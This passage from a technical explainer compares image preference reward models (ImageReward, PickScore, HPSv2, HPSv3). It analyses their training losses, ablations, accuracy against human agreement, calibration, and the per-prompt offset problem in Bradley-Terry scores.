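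The spread therefore makes the prediction less confident. The loss rises from 0.13 to 0.25 if people chose the image with the higher mean, and falls from 2.13 to 1.49 if they chose the other one. With the means held 2 apart, the spread lowers the average loss when people choose the image with the higher mean less than about 83% of the time. Training can thus lead the network to predict a large spread for the kinds of images on which it is often wrong.

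For a single pair, the spread isn't needed, since a gap of 1.24 with no spread gives the same 0.78. It helps when an image is compared with several others. Suppose image A has a mean of 2, image B a mean of 0 and image C a mean of −2. Without spread, A beats B with probability 0.88, and so does B against C. Now suppose B is in an unusual style that some people love and others hate, so both probabilities should be closer to 0.5. Changing B's mean can't achieve this, because moving it closer to A moves it further from C. Giving B a variance of 4 lowers both probabilities to 0.78.

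HPSv3 always predicts that the image with the higher mean will win, whatever the spread. The bell curve for the difference is symmetric around μ₁ − μ₂, and the logistic curve is symmetric around zero, so the average is above 0.5 exactly when μ₁ is greater than μ₂. The predicted preferences are therefore still transitive.

HPSv3 can, however, predict patterns that the ordinary model rules out. Suppose image A has a mean score of 2 and image D has a mean of 1, both with zero variance. HPSv3 predicts that A beats D with probability 0.73. Against a third image with a mean of 0 and a variance of 16, the probability drops to 0.68, even though that image has a lower mean than D. People might well choose this way if D were dull and the third image divisive.

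In practice, the spread usually goes unused. The sample code that MizzenAI, the company behind HPSv3, published with the model keeps only the first of the two outputs, labeled in a comment as the mean, and so does the example in its code repository. Anyone who follows these examples gets one number per image, as with the older models, so a divisive picture can have the same score as one that everybody finds mildly pleasant.

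Even with both outputs, the score is still one-dimensional. The spread shows how uncertain the score is, but it doesn't separate the effect of the cat's missing horns from the effect of its sharp fur.

### Which of HPSv3's changes helped?

Ma and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change one part of the model at a time, and measured preference accuracy on the test sets of all four projects. The first four rows below show models trained on HPSv3's full training data. The last three show the 7B network trained on only one older dataset.

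| Network and training data | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14, full data | 62.4% | 63.9% | 82.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, full data, loss with spread | 57.9% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, full data, ordinary loss | 66.1% | 70.6% | 85.3% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, full data, loss with spread | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
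| Qwen2-VL-7B, ImageReward data only | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, Pick-a-Pic data only | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, HPDv2 data only | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% | 66.6% |

The new loss raises accuracy on HPDv3's test set by only 0.6 percentage points, from 76.3% to 76.9%. The gain is 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic and almost zero on HPDv2. A larger gain on Pick-a-Pic is plausible because its labels come from single users and are probably noisier. The paper gives one result per setting and no margin of error, so the 0.6-point gain could partly be chance.

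Changing the network has a much bigger effect. With the ordinary loss, the 7B model scores 12.8 points higher than CLIP on HPDv3. The smaller Qwen model, with two billion weights, is also a vision-language model, but it does worse than CLIP on three of the four test sets, so the size of the model seems to matter at least as much as its type.

A large network isn't enough by itself either. Trained only on Pick-a-Pic, the 7B model scored 70.6% on that dataset's test set, about the same as PickScore, which uses a much smaller CLIP network. On HPDv3, the 7B model scored at most 66.6% when trained on any of the older datasets, and CLIP scored 63.5% even with all the new data. The 7B model trained on the new data scored almost 77%.

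Part of this gain may come from similarity between the training and test data, because HPDv3's test pairs are more like the newly annotated training pairs than like anything in the older datasets. On the three older test sets, the full HPSv3 scores 1.3 to 3.1 points higher than the same network trained only on the matching dataset, which suggests a real but smaller improvement.

### The four models side by side

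| | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Trained annotators from a company | 4,375 users of a web app | 50 contractors, with 7 checkers | 9 to 19 annotators per new pair; mostly single judges for older data |
| What they did | Ranked 4 to 9 images, ties allowed | Chose between 2 images, ties allowed | Ranked 4 images in the training set | Chose between 2 images for the new pairs |
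| Number of pairs | 136,892, including the test set | 583,747 for training | 645,090 for training | 1.52 million for training |
| Source of training images | Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion and related models | Four generators and COCO photographs | Old and new generators, Midjourney and high-quality photographs |
| Starting network | BLIP | CLIP-H | CLIP ViT-H/14 (the same as CLIP-H) | Qwen2-VL-7B |
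| How the score arises | Small head on combined features | Scaled inner product | Scaled inner product | Small head; the mean serves as the score |
| Loss | Bradley-Terry, without ties | Bradley-Terry, with ties as half-wins | Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry averaged over normal distributions |
| Weights changed | 30% of the transformer layers, plus the head | CLIP-H fine-tuned | Last 20 image layers and last 11 text layers | All |
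| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Batch size | 64 | 128 | 128 | 384 |

### The same recipe in 2026

Researchers still build scalar reward models in this way, with larger networks and many more votes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard for AI models. Visitors to Arena enter a prompt, see images from two generators without knowing which made them, and vote for the better one. The votes date from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover more than 100 generators. After removing careless voters and poor prompts, Ban and colleagues had about 5 million pairs, though they give the number as 5.6 million in one experiment.

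As in Pick-a-Pic, people judge images for their own prompts, but the dataset has roughly nine times as many choices and covers far more generators. The network is Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model with about 27 billion weights. For each image, it reads a fixed instruction, the prompt and the image, followed by a special marker. A single linear layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the features at this marker. The loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, without a predicted spread.

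Ban and colleagues trained for one pass over the votes, at a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ with about 1,000 pairs per batch. They also made small random changes to the colours of the training images and added noise, to make the score depend less on such details.

They tested whether so many votes are necessary by saving the reward model at several points during training and using each version to train a generator. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a vision-language model, compared each trained generator's images with those of the original generator. The trained generator won 53.7% of the comparisons when its reward model had been trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all 5.6 million.

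Each increase in votes helped, but the first 100,000 brought most of the improvement. The result is also less direct than a test on human choices, because each generator was trained with other rewards besides this score and an AI model did the judging. Ban and colleagues trained each version only once.

HPSv3++, a second model from 2026, departs further from the original design. It uses a backbone with eight billion weights and adds a component that estimates, from the image, how capable the generator was. The user also has to enter how far the generator has progressed in reinforcement learning. These additions are meant to keep scores comparable between weak and strong generators and between stages of training. The output is still one number, but the same image and prompt can get a different score if the user enters a different training step.

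## How well do the scores predict what people choose?

Preference accuracy is the share of image pairs, among those the model did not train on, in which it gives the preferred image the higher score. Suppose people preferred the elf-eared cat to the blurred one. A model that scores them 27.1 and 26.8 is counted as correct, and so is a model that scores them 30 and 20, because the size of the gap does not affect accuracy.

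Random guessing scores 50% when every comparison has a winner. On Pick-a-Pic the chance level is 56.8%, because users could declare a tie. Kirstain and colleagues give a model one point for matching the user's label, half a point if either the label or the prediction is a tie but not both, and zero otherwise. Picking one of the two images at random still averages 50% under this rule. Always answering "tie" earns a full point for each tie and half a point for every other comparison, so the average is (1 + t) / 2, where t is the share of labels that are ties. This equals 56.8% if 13.6% of the labels are ties, or 68 of the 500 test examples.

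Kirstain and colleagues don't explain how their random baseline works, but the aesthetics predictor's score of exactly 56.8% fits this reading. They chose the best tie threshold for each model, and a model with no useful signal does best by predicting a tie for every pair.

PickScore's 70.5% on this test is therefore 13.7 points above chance. ImageReward gets 65.1% on its own test, which is 15.1 points above the 50% expected by chance.

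### Results on the four test sets

Ma and colleagues compare all four models in the HPSv3 paper. The first two columns of figures are baselines from CLIP, before any training on preferences, and from the aesthetics predictor.

| Test set | CLIP ViT-H/14 | Aesthetics predictor | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 57.1% | 57.4% | 65.1% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 66.8% |
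| Pick-a-Pic | 60.8% | 56.8% | 61.1% | 70.5% | 63.8% | 72.8% |
| HPDv2 | 65.1% | 76.8% | 74.0% | 79.8% | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| HPDv3 | 48.6% | 59.9% | 58.6% | 65.6% | 65.3% | 76.9% |

Many of these numbers were published before the paper. For the older models, the ImageReward and HPDv2 rows match what Wu and colleagues published in 2023, except that they reported 62.9% for PickScore on the ImageReward test. Most of the older Pick-a-Pic figures match those of Kirstain and colleagues, which include half points for ties. The HPSv3 column and the HPDv3 row are new. Ma and colleagues don't mention ties in describing their tests. If they left out tied pairs, the chance level for HPSv3's 72.8% is 50%, and that score isn't comparable with PickScore's 70.5%.

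Each team therefore reported its model's results on its own test set, and each model came first there when its paper appeared. HPSv3 was also trained on data from all three older projects, so all of these test sets resemble some of its training data. Even so, MPS, a preference model from 2024, scores higher than HPSv3 on the ImageReward test, at 67.5%.

All the older scorers do much worse on HPDv3, which contains newer images, than on HPDv2. PickScore falls from 79.8% to 65.6%, HPSv2 from 83.3% to 65.3%, and ImageReward from 74.0% to 58.6%. Plain CLIP is slightly below chance on HPDv3. Part of the drop may be because the HPDv3 pairs are harder, since HPSv3 also falls, by 8.5 points. The training data probably matters too, because HPSv3's own 7B network reached only 66.6% on HPDv3 when it was trained on HPDv2 alone. A scorer seems to need training examples from roughly the same generation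 of images as those it scores.

The aesthetics predictor beats ImageReward on HPDv2 even though it doesn't read the prompt. Much of that test set must be predictable from looks alone, which fits the instruction to rank a clear image above a distorted one that follows the prompt better.

A scorer with an accuracy of 60–70% can still be useful when there are many images to choose from. Xu and colleagues had three annotators compare different scorers' top picks from sets of 9, 25 or 64 images. ImageReward's picks won 77.1% of the time against random picks and 69.3% of the time against CLIP's. The paper's headline claim that ImageReward outperforms CLIP "by 38.6%" appears to come from the second figure, since 69.3% is 38.6% higher than 50%. The claim doesn't describe the difference in preference accuracy, which was 65.1% for ImageReward and 54.8% for the version of CLIP they used.

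### How often people agree with each other

Whether 65% is a poor result depends on how often people agree with one another. Xu and colleagues measured this on 778 image pairs from 40 other prompts. Two annotators agreed on 65.3% of the pairs, and two researchers on 71.2%. ImageReward's scores matched the annotators' choices 65.3% of the time, as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

The model may still have room to improve, depending on how disagreement is spread across the pairs. Suppose that in every pair, 78% of people prefer the same image. Two random people then agree about 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²), but a model that always picks the more popular image matches 78% of individual choices. If instead people split evenly on 69% of the pairs and agree completely on the rest, two people again agree about 66% of the time, but no model can beat that figure, because any guess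 about a person's choice on an evenly split pair has a 50% chance of being right.

If two people agree at a rate a, the best possible accuracy on individual people's choices lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. For a = 65.3%, the limit is between 65% and 78%, so HPSv3's 66.8% on the ImageReward test could be close to the limit or 11 points below it. The limit may also be somewhat higher than this, since Xu and colleagues drew their test prompts from annotators who agreed more often with the researchers.

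Ten people ranked the images for each HPDv2 test prompt, so Wu and colleagues could measure both quantities. Two single annotators agreed on 78.1% of comparisons, and one annotator agreed with the averaged ranking on 85.0%. The formula allows 78.1% to 87.5%, so the two figures fit together. (The matching figure from Xu and colleagues does not fit. They report that an annotator agrees with the majority only 53.9% of the time, although a person should agree with the majority at least as often as with another random person.)

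Wu and colleagues point out that HPSv2's 83.3% is between the two human figures. Their breakdown by generator indicates that the second, higher figure is the fair comparison. The breakdown includes nine accuracies for comparisons with COCO photographs, each based on 100 pairs of images, and all nine are whole percentages. They have to be if each pair has one label from the averaged ranking, but this would be very unlikely if the model had to match ten separate annotators on each pair. Weighting the whole breakdown by the number of pairs gives 83.3% again, so the overall figure uses the same labels. A single annotator matches those labels 85.0% of the time. HPSv2 is therefore a little worse than one person at predicting the group's preferences, even after its makers tuned it on this test set, and HPSv3 is about as good as one person.

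The same breakdown shows how much the accuracy depends on which generators the test set compares:

| Generators compared | Two annotators agree | HPSv2's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE | 93.1% | 98.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and LAFITE | 88.3% | 92.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and VQGAN+CLIP | 81.9% | 70.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 65.2% | 72.0% |
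| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2 | 62.1% | 67.5% |
| FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP | 61.6% | 51.5% |

HPSv2 would score near 99% on a test set made only of pairs like the first, and near 68% on one made only of pairs like the fifth. The ImageReward test set contains only images from Stable Diffusion, which are often close in quality, while HPDv2 includes images from generators as weak as GLIDE. We can therefore learn little about HPSv2 from the gap between its 65.7% on the ImageReward test set and its 83.3% on HPDv2.

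VQGAN+CLIP is an exception to this pattern, because people agree fairly well on whether it or Stable Diffusion 1.4 made the better image, yet HPSv2 gets almost 30% of these pairs wrong. VQGAN+CLIP adjusts an image step by step to raise its CLIP score. HPSv2 is a retrained CLIP, so HPSv2 may be overrating images that suit its own network.

HPDv3 has no comparable figure for human agreement. Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" between annotators of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPDv2, but give no formula. The HPDv2 figure is far below the 78.1% agreement that Wu and colleagues found, so convergence must measure something else, and we can't use it to judge whether HPSv3's 76.9% is good. It does suggest that people disagreed less over HPDv3 than over HPDv2. If so, human disagreement is unlikely to explain why the older scorers do worse on HPDv3.

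### Is PickScore better than people?

On Pick-a-Pic's test set, PickScore predicted which of two images a user preferred with 70.5% accuracy. Human judges, who saw a stranger's prompt and two images, guessed the stranger's preference with 68.0% accuracy. Kirstain and colleagues, whose friends and coworkers served as the judges, call PickScore's performance superhuman.

Someone who asks for a giant, fluffy ninja teddy bear may have a particular bear in mind, or may want a picture for a child's birthday card. An annotator judging the images can't tell which. Kirstain and colleagues claim only that PickScore predicts users' choices better than annotators who don't know the user's context, idea and motivation.

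Like the judges, PickScore has no information about the birthday card, but it was trained on more than half a million choices from the same app. It could learn from them what the app's users tend to like, and the judges had no such training. The training data may even include choices by the test users, because Kirstain and colleagues excluded the test prompts but not the people who wrote them.

The scoring rule probably also helped the model somewhat. With half points for ties, "tie" is the better guess whenever neither image has more than a 50% chance of being the user's choice. The researchers tuned PickScore's tie threshold on validation data to get the highest score. The human judges could also declare ties, but no one tuned their threshold for doing so.

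Finally, the difference is small. On 500 examples, 2.5 percentage points is 12.5 points in total, and each figure has a sampling error of up to about two percentage points. Kirstain and colleagues report ±0.142 for PickScore's result, but that number comes from training the model three times and doesn't account for the choice of test examples. A better yardstick would be how often users repeat their choice when they see the same two images a week later, which the paper doesn't report.

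### Ranking whole generators

Developers often care more about which generator is better overall than about single pairs. The usual test is to rank several generators by their average score and compare the result with a human ranking. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the test by Ma and colleagues, the correlation is 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.81 for PickScore, 0.77 for ImageReward and 0.30 for CLIP.

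These figures rest on very few generators. The HPDv3 benchmark has 11, and the correlation may use only ten. Ma and colleagues also report a Kendall's τ of 0.8222 for HPSv3. Kendall's τ is the number of generator pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten generators form 45 pairs, and 41 right and 4 wrong gives (41 − 4) / 45 = 0.8222. Eleven generators form 55 pairs, and without ties no number of errors gives that value. A few swaps in the ranking are enough to change the correlation from 0.94 to 0.87. Seven of the 11 generators also supplied training images for HPSv3.

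ImageReward shows how unstable such correlations are. Xu and colleagues ranked six generators themselves and compared ImageReward's scores with that ranking. The correlation was 1.00 with real users' prompts and 0.77 with COCO captions as prompts. Kirstain and colleagues tested ImageReward on 45 generator settings, with ratings calculated from about 14,000 choices by app users, and found a correlation of only 0.49. Those settings come from four generators at different guidance scales, so they aren't independent cases.

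A scorer can rank generators well even if it is often wrong about single pairs, because random errors cancel out over many prompts. Suppose people prefer generator A's image to generator B's for 60% of prompts, and the scorer matches their choice 65% of the time, whichever image they prefer. It then gives A the higher score for 53% of prompts (0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35). With 1,000 prompts, A would rank first about 97% of the time. Systematic errors do not cancel out. If the scorer gives higher scores to saturated colours and B uses them heavily, B's scores will be inflated however many prompts are used.

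A high correlation can also come mostly from easy cases. People can easily tell Kolors, at the top of the HPDv3 benchmark, from Stable Diffusion 2.0, at the bottom, without a reward model. But the four best generators are within 0.3 points of each other on HPSv3's scale, and HPSv2 gave identical scores to three of them (Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1-dev).

### Tests by other groups

Researchers with no stake in these four models have tested them less often. *Omni-Reward* (2025) evaluates PickScore, excluding ties, on a broad set of tasks, many of them outside text-to-image generation. PickScore averages 61.0% over the seven tasks with a result, with individual tasks ranging from 49.2% to 76.0%. The paper's own Bradley-Terry model averages 73.7% over nine tasks.

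*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks, including text-to-image generation. The outputs come from 23 recent models and agents. Hu and colleagues kept pairs on which human experts strongly agreed, and people get over 90% right. Gemini 3 Pro, a general vision-language model not specially trained to score images, got 75% to 80%, depending on the task. GPT-4o, a popular judge until then, got 59%. These results are not comparable with HPSv3's 76.9% on HPDv3, because the pairs and the level of human agreement differ.

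This benchmark has become a common test for new reward models, and scalar models trained only on preferences no longer lead it. *Think Before You Score* (2026) reports that its nine-billion-parameter model, which reasons before it scores, beats every specialised reward model it was compared with on the text-to-image pairs. Here too, the team tested its own model, though on somebody else's data.

Independent data can also have faults. *RubricRM* (2026) found wrong labels and mismatched images in GenAI-Bench, another set of human comparisons. Three experts relabelled the pairs, and *RubricRM* kept only those on which all three agreed with the original label. This removes errors but also pairs on which people honestly differ, so any reasonable model should score higher on the cleaned set.

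*T2I-Eval-R1* (Ma, Lan et al., 2025) compared scores with people's ratings of single images instead of their choices between two. The Spearman correlation with the overall ratings was 0.39 for PickScore and 0.40 for ImageReward, against 0.87 between annotators. On a second benchmark, which covers only how faithfully an image follows its prompt, the correlation was 0.43 for PickScore and 0.62 for ImageReward, against 0.72 between annotators.

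Those correlations probably cover images made for many different prompts, which makes the task harder than any in the accuracy tests. Preference accuracy depends only on the order of two images made for the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every image made for a cat prompt and subtracting 10 from every image made for a castle prompt would make almost any cat outscore almost any castle, but it wouldn't change the accuracy on any of the four test sets.

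## What does the score of a single image mean?

Shifting the scores of all cat images by 10 leaves the training loss unchanged as well as the accuracy. Let r(x, y) be the score of image y for prompt x, and let g(x) be the prompt offset, which can be any function of the prompt alone. With g(x) added to every score, the gap between a winner y_w and a loser y_l becomes

[r(x, y_w) + g(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + g(x)] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

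Both images share the prompt, so g(x) drops out, and the loss −log σ(gap) keeps its value. HPSv3's loss has the same blind spot.

Suppose two images for prompt A score 2.0 and 1.0, and two images for prompt B score 0.5 and −0.5. Then suppose somebody adds 3 to both of B's scores.

| Image | Original score | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, first image | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Prompt A, second image | 1.0 | 1.0 |
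| Prompt B, first image | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Prompt B, second image | −0.5 | 2.5 |

In both columns, the two images for each prompt score 1 apart, so the model predicts that 73% of people prefer the first image. But a filter that keeps every image scoring above 1.5 keeps one of the four images before the shift and three after it, including both of B's. More votes between images for the same prompt would not show which column is right, however many were collected.

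The published examples for HPSv2 include such a case. Deliberate, a community variant of Stable Diffusion, made both the rooftop cat, which scored 29.93, and a picture of a "young lion beastman" at a medieval market, which scored 30.13. The votes behind HPSv2 are no direct evidence that the beastman is the better picture.

### Islands of comparisons

In the original Bradley-Terry model, the meaning of a single score depends on which items have been compared. The comparisons form a graph, with a point for each item and a line between any two items that somebody has compared. If the lines connect all the points, directly or through other points, the scores are determined up to one constant added to all of them. If the graph is in separate pieces, each piece has its own free constant, so scores from different pieces can't be compared. For example, the ratings of two chess clubs have no common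 scale if their members never play each other.

Bradley's tasters never compared the third product with the fourth, but other comparisons linked the two, so the model could still predict a result. HPSv2's training data have no such links between prompts. They consist of 107,515 separate groups of four images, and more votes within a group don't link it to any other.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast the use of the Bradley-Terry model to rank chatbots with its use in reward modelling for text. In a public chatbot arena, 130 models had played more than 1.7 million matches, an average of over 26,000 each. In reward modelling, each response often appears in only one pair, so N responses come with only N/2 comparisons. Linking all N responses would take at least N − 1 comparisons, so separate scores for each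 response could not be put on one scale.

### Can a shared network settle the offset?

A real reward model computes all its scores with one network instead of fitting each image's score separately. This is the best argument that the offset is less arbitrary than the algebra implies.

Sun and colleagues prove a convergence result for such networks. They assume that a fixed embedding turns each prompt and response into a list of d numbers, and that the true reward is a smooth function of that list. They also assume that near-certain preferences are rare in the data, and that training gets close to the lowest possible loss. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on the error of the predicted probabilities then shrinks with the number of comparisons n in proportion to

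n^(−b / (b + d)), where b = (1 + α)β

β measures how smooth the reward is, and α measures how rare near-certain preferences are. The errors in the score gaps also shrink across most of the embedding space, so the network recovers the true rewards up to an additive constant.

The rate depends heavily on d. With b = 2 and d = 10, halving the bound takes 64 times as many comparisons. With d = 1,024, the length of the lists HPSv2's encoders produce, it takes 2⁵¹³ times as many. Real images and prompts probably vary in far fewer directions that matter, so actual networks may learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

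The theorem bounds the average error over pairs like those in the training data, and its proof covers pairs whose images have different prompts. If the two images in every training pair share a prompt x, adding a smooth function g(x) to the score changes none of the probabilities in that average. The score is then determined only up to one constant per prompt again, rather than a single constant for all prompts.

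The defence still holds in part, because a network can't easily assign unrelated offsets to similar prompts. "A cat on a rooftop" and "a cat on a roof" will get nearly the same offset. PickScore and HPSv2 are more restricted, because their scores come from the inner product of two unit vectors, one for the prompt and one for the image. The text encoder can raise the scores of all images for a prompt only through a component that the image vectors share, and only up to a limit. ImageReward and HPSv3 add a small network at the end, which has no such limit.

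Pretraining links scores for different prompts, because CLIP's original training compared scores across captions. For example, a castle picture with its own prompt can be compared to a soup picture with its own prompt in two steps. The first step replaces the castle picture with the soup picture but keeps the castle prompt. The second keeps the soup picture and replaces the castle prompt with the soup prompt. Adding the two score gaps gives the difference between the castle's score and the soup's.

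Both gaps are very large, since hardly anyone would match a castle prompt to a bowl of soup, and large gaps are the hardest to measure. In the bound that Sun and colleagues derive, the error in a gap grows with 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the preference. The same small error in probability therefore causes an error in the gap about 25 times larger at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. The castle's lead over the soup would be the small difference between two large and poorly known numbers. Later training on same-prompt votes does not keep this difference fixed, and may shift it as a side effect of changing the shared weights.

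Su and colleagues nevertheless describe pointwise scores as "absolute quality assessments suitable for thresholding, filtering". Their own test scores one image under a correct and an incorrect caption. HPSv2 was right 66.3% of the time and HPSv3 76.5%, with chance at 50%. An arbitrary offset would have pushed these results towards chance, so the offsets carry some information. But the test doesn't compare different images. The correlations with people's ratings of single images are a closer test of how well the scores would work for filtering data, and on that measure PickScore and ImageReward fell far short of the agreement between annotators.

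### Would votes across prompts help?

A direct solution is to ask people to compare images made for different prompts. HPSv2's training set has 107,515 islands (groups of images with no comparisons between them), so linking them all would take at least 107,514 such votes. That's feasible, since the training set already contains 645,090 comparisons, about six times as many, but a link made of one vote would be very noisy.

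Sun and colleagues tested cross-prompt comparisons on text. For each of six language models and two datasets, they collected 40,000 comparisons, either between two responses to the same prompt or between two randomly chosen prompt-response pairs. They used existing reward models in place of human annotators. The reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons were better at choosing among responses.

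The advantage of mixing prompts came mainly from variety. When the two responses to a prompt were the middle two of ten, and so nearly equal in quality, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, and mixing prompts helped a lot. When the two were the best and worst of the ten, mixing prompts made much less difference. Randomly chosen pairs were about as close in quality as the middle two, so the problem is probably common in practice.

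However, this experiment doesn't show that scores became comparable across prompts. Sun and colleagues measured success by selection among responses to the same prompt, which the offset doesn't affect. The simulated annotators are also reward models, and if they were trained on same-prompt votes, their judgements across prompts contain their own offsets.

Comparing images made from different prompts would be harder for human annotators than for simulated ones. They would have to decide whether one image is better as a picture of a cat than another is as a picture of a castle, rather than which of two cat pictures is better. Some people would judge how well each image fulfils its prompt, and others would choose the subject they like.

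### What is a gap of one point worth?

Within a single prompt, the offset is harmless, but the size of a gap still needs interpretation. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap gives

r₁ − r₂ = log(p / (1 − p))

The difference between two images' scores is the log-odds that people prefer the first image. If the model is calibrated, a gap of 1 means that 73% of people prefer the first image. Calibrated means that among all the pairs for which the model predicts 73%, people choose the favoured image 73% of the time. Doubling every score would raise the predicted 73% to 88% without changing the order of any two images, so you can't tell from preference accuracy whether a model is calibrated.

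Near-unanimous labels make calibration harder. The score gap should be 2.9 if 95% of people prefer one image, and 4.6 if 99% do. But training on labels that record only the winner keeps widening the gap, and HPSv3's filter removed many of the contested pairs that would have limited it.

The training settings also slow the growth of the score scale. Wu and colleagues trained HPSv2 with a declining learning rate and a weight decay of 0.35, which pulls the weights towards zero. But they chose their settings for accuracy alone, so the search did not favour a calibrated scale.

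Converting published HPSv2 points into probabilities also requires τ, the learned number that scaled the score during training. If 1/τ is 100, a lead of one published point gives the higher-scoring image a 73% predicted chance of being preferred. That chance is 62% if 1/τ is 50 and 88% if it is 200. The paper doesn't give the value of τ. The factor of 100 in the published score suggests that 1/τ is close to 100, but confirming this requires checking the released weights.

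The paper's data on generators allow a rough check. If each annotator independently chooses an image with probability p, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaging HPSv2 scores over the four styles of the benchmark, and taking 1/τ to be 100, gives the following:

| Generators compared | Gap in average HPSv2 score | Agreement implied by the gap | Agreement measured |
|---|---|---|---|
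| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE | 3.63 | 95% | 93.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and LAFITE | 2.36 | 84% | 90.6% |
| VQGAN+CLIP and FuseDream | 1.11 | 63% | 61.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and VQGAN+CLIP | 0.56 | 54% | 81.9% |

The first three rows fit reasonably well. With 1/τ at 50, the implied agreement in the first row would drop to 76%, and with 1/τ at 200, the third row would rise to 82%, so 100 looks plausible. The last row is far off, partly because the calculation treats every pair of images as if it had the average gap, so large gaps in opposite directions cancel out. HPSv2 also seems to overrate VQGAN+CLIP, as its low accuracy on these pairs suggested.

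This is much weaker than a proper calibration test. The scores and the agreement figures come from different sets of prompts, and Wu and colleagues tuned HPSv2 on the set used to measure agreement. A calibration test would sort held-out pairs into groups by predicted probability and compare each group's predictions with the actual votes.

If the rough conversion holds, the rooftop cat, which scored 29.93, has a chance of only 55% of beating another generator's cat that scored 29.71, and only 63% against one that scored 29.39.

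HPSv3 uses a much wider scale than HPSv2. Its averages for 11 generators span 10.8 points, while HPSv2's averages for 20 generators on animation prompts span 4.9. At a gap of 4.9, the lower-scoring image would win about once in 135 comparisons. At a gap of 10.8, it would win about once in 49,000, which is hard to believe because annotators sometimes click on the wrong image. Including HPSv3's predicted spread would make that figure less extreme, but the usual code discards it. So a one-point lead in HPSv3 doesn't mean the same as a one-point lead in HPSv2, and a ten-point lead mainly means that the model predicts a near-certain win.

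### Choosing among images for one prompt

The offset and scale of the scores don't affect best-of-n selection. If every score for a prompt rises by 3 or doubles, the same image still has the highest score.

Sun and colleagues argue more generally that selection requires only the correct order, so a learned score can be any strictly increasing function of the true reward. Their formal condition requires the correct order for any two prompt-response pairs, even when the prompts differ. This is stricter than necessary for best-of-n selection, which would choose the same images even with a different increasing function for each prompt.

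In one experiment, classifiers were trained to predict from a response alone whether it had won its comparison. Their outputs are not Bradley-Terry scores. Yet when each model chose the best of 500 responses, the classifiers generally beat the Bradley-Terry models, except when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

Proving that a model has learned the correct order from noisy votes is harder. Sun and colleagues give a lower bound, but it guarantees even 50% correct orderings only if the model matches more than 98% of the annotators' labels. No image reward model comes close to this, so the evidence for selection has to come from experiments.

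Xu and colleagues tested how well scorers find the preferred images and the ones to discard, using 371 prompts with eight images each. With two picks per prompt, ImageReward scored 63.1% at finding preferred images and 70.9% at finding those to discard, against 48.5% and 51.8% for CLIP. A test like this can support using a score to choose among images for the same prompt, but it can't show that the top-scoring image is good, because all eight may be bad.

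### Averages over prompts

If two generators receive the same prompts, the offset also cancels in the difference between their average scores, because each prompt adds the same g(x) to both generators' scores.

Comparing two generators by their average scores depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose generator A leads generator B by 0.1 on nine prompts and trails by 2 on the tenth. A has the higher score on 90% of the prompts but the lower average. The average is the better summary if the size of the gaps is meaningful. Counting the prompts on which each generator leads uses only the order of the scores.

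Shared prompts also affect how to read the error margins. Wu and colleagues split the 800 prompts of each style into ten groups and report the standard deviation of the group averages. For photos, Stable Diffusion 1.4 gets 27.27 ± 0.226 and version 2.0 gets 27.46 ± 0.198. The lead of 0.19 is smaller than either margin, but the margin for the lead itself could be much smaller, because part of each generator's margin comes from differences between groups of prompts, and the groups were the same for both. Checking this would require subtracting the scores prompt by prompt before averaging.

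Comparisons between styles are less reliable, because each style's set of prompts may have a different offset. Stable Diffusion 2.0's averages of 27.48 on animation and 26.86 on painting therefore don't show that it is better at animation. Comparing how two generators' averages change between styles avoids this problem, since the offsets affect both generators equally. From animation to photos, GLIDE's average rises by 1.16, while Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0's falls by 0.25. So by HPSv2's scores, GLIDE is weaker than Dreamlike on both styles, but by less on photos.

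ImageReward's comparison of six generators needs the same care. Openjourney, another variant of Stable Diffusion, came first on real users' prompts and third on COCO captions:

| Generator | Average on user prompts | Average on COCO captions |
|---|---|---|
| Openjourney | 0.2614 | −0.0455 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1-base | 0.2458 | 0.1553 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.2114 | 0.5387 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.1344 | −0.0857 |
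| Versatile Diffusion | −0.2470 | −0.5485 |
| CogView2 | −1.2376 | −0.8510 |

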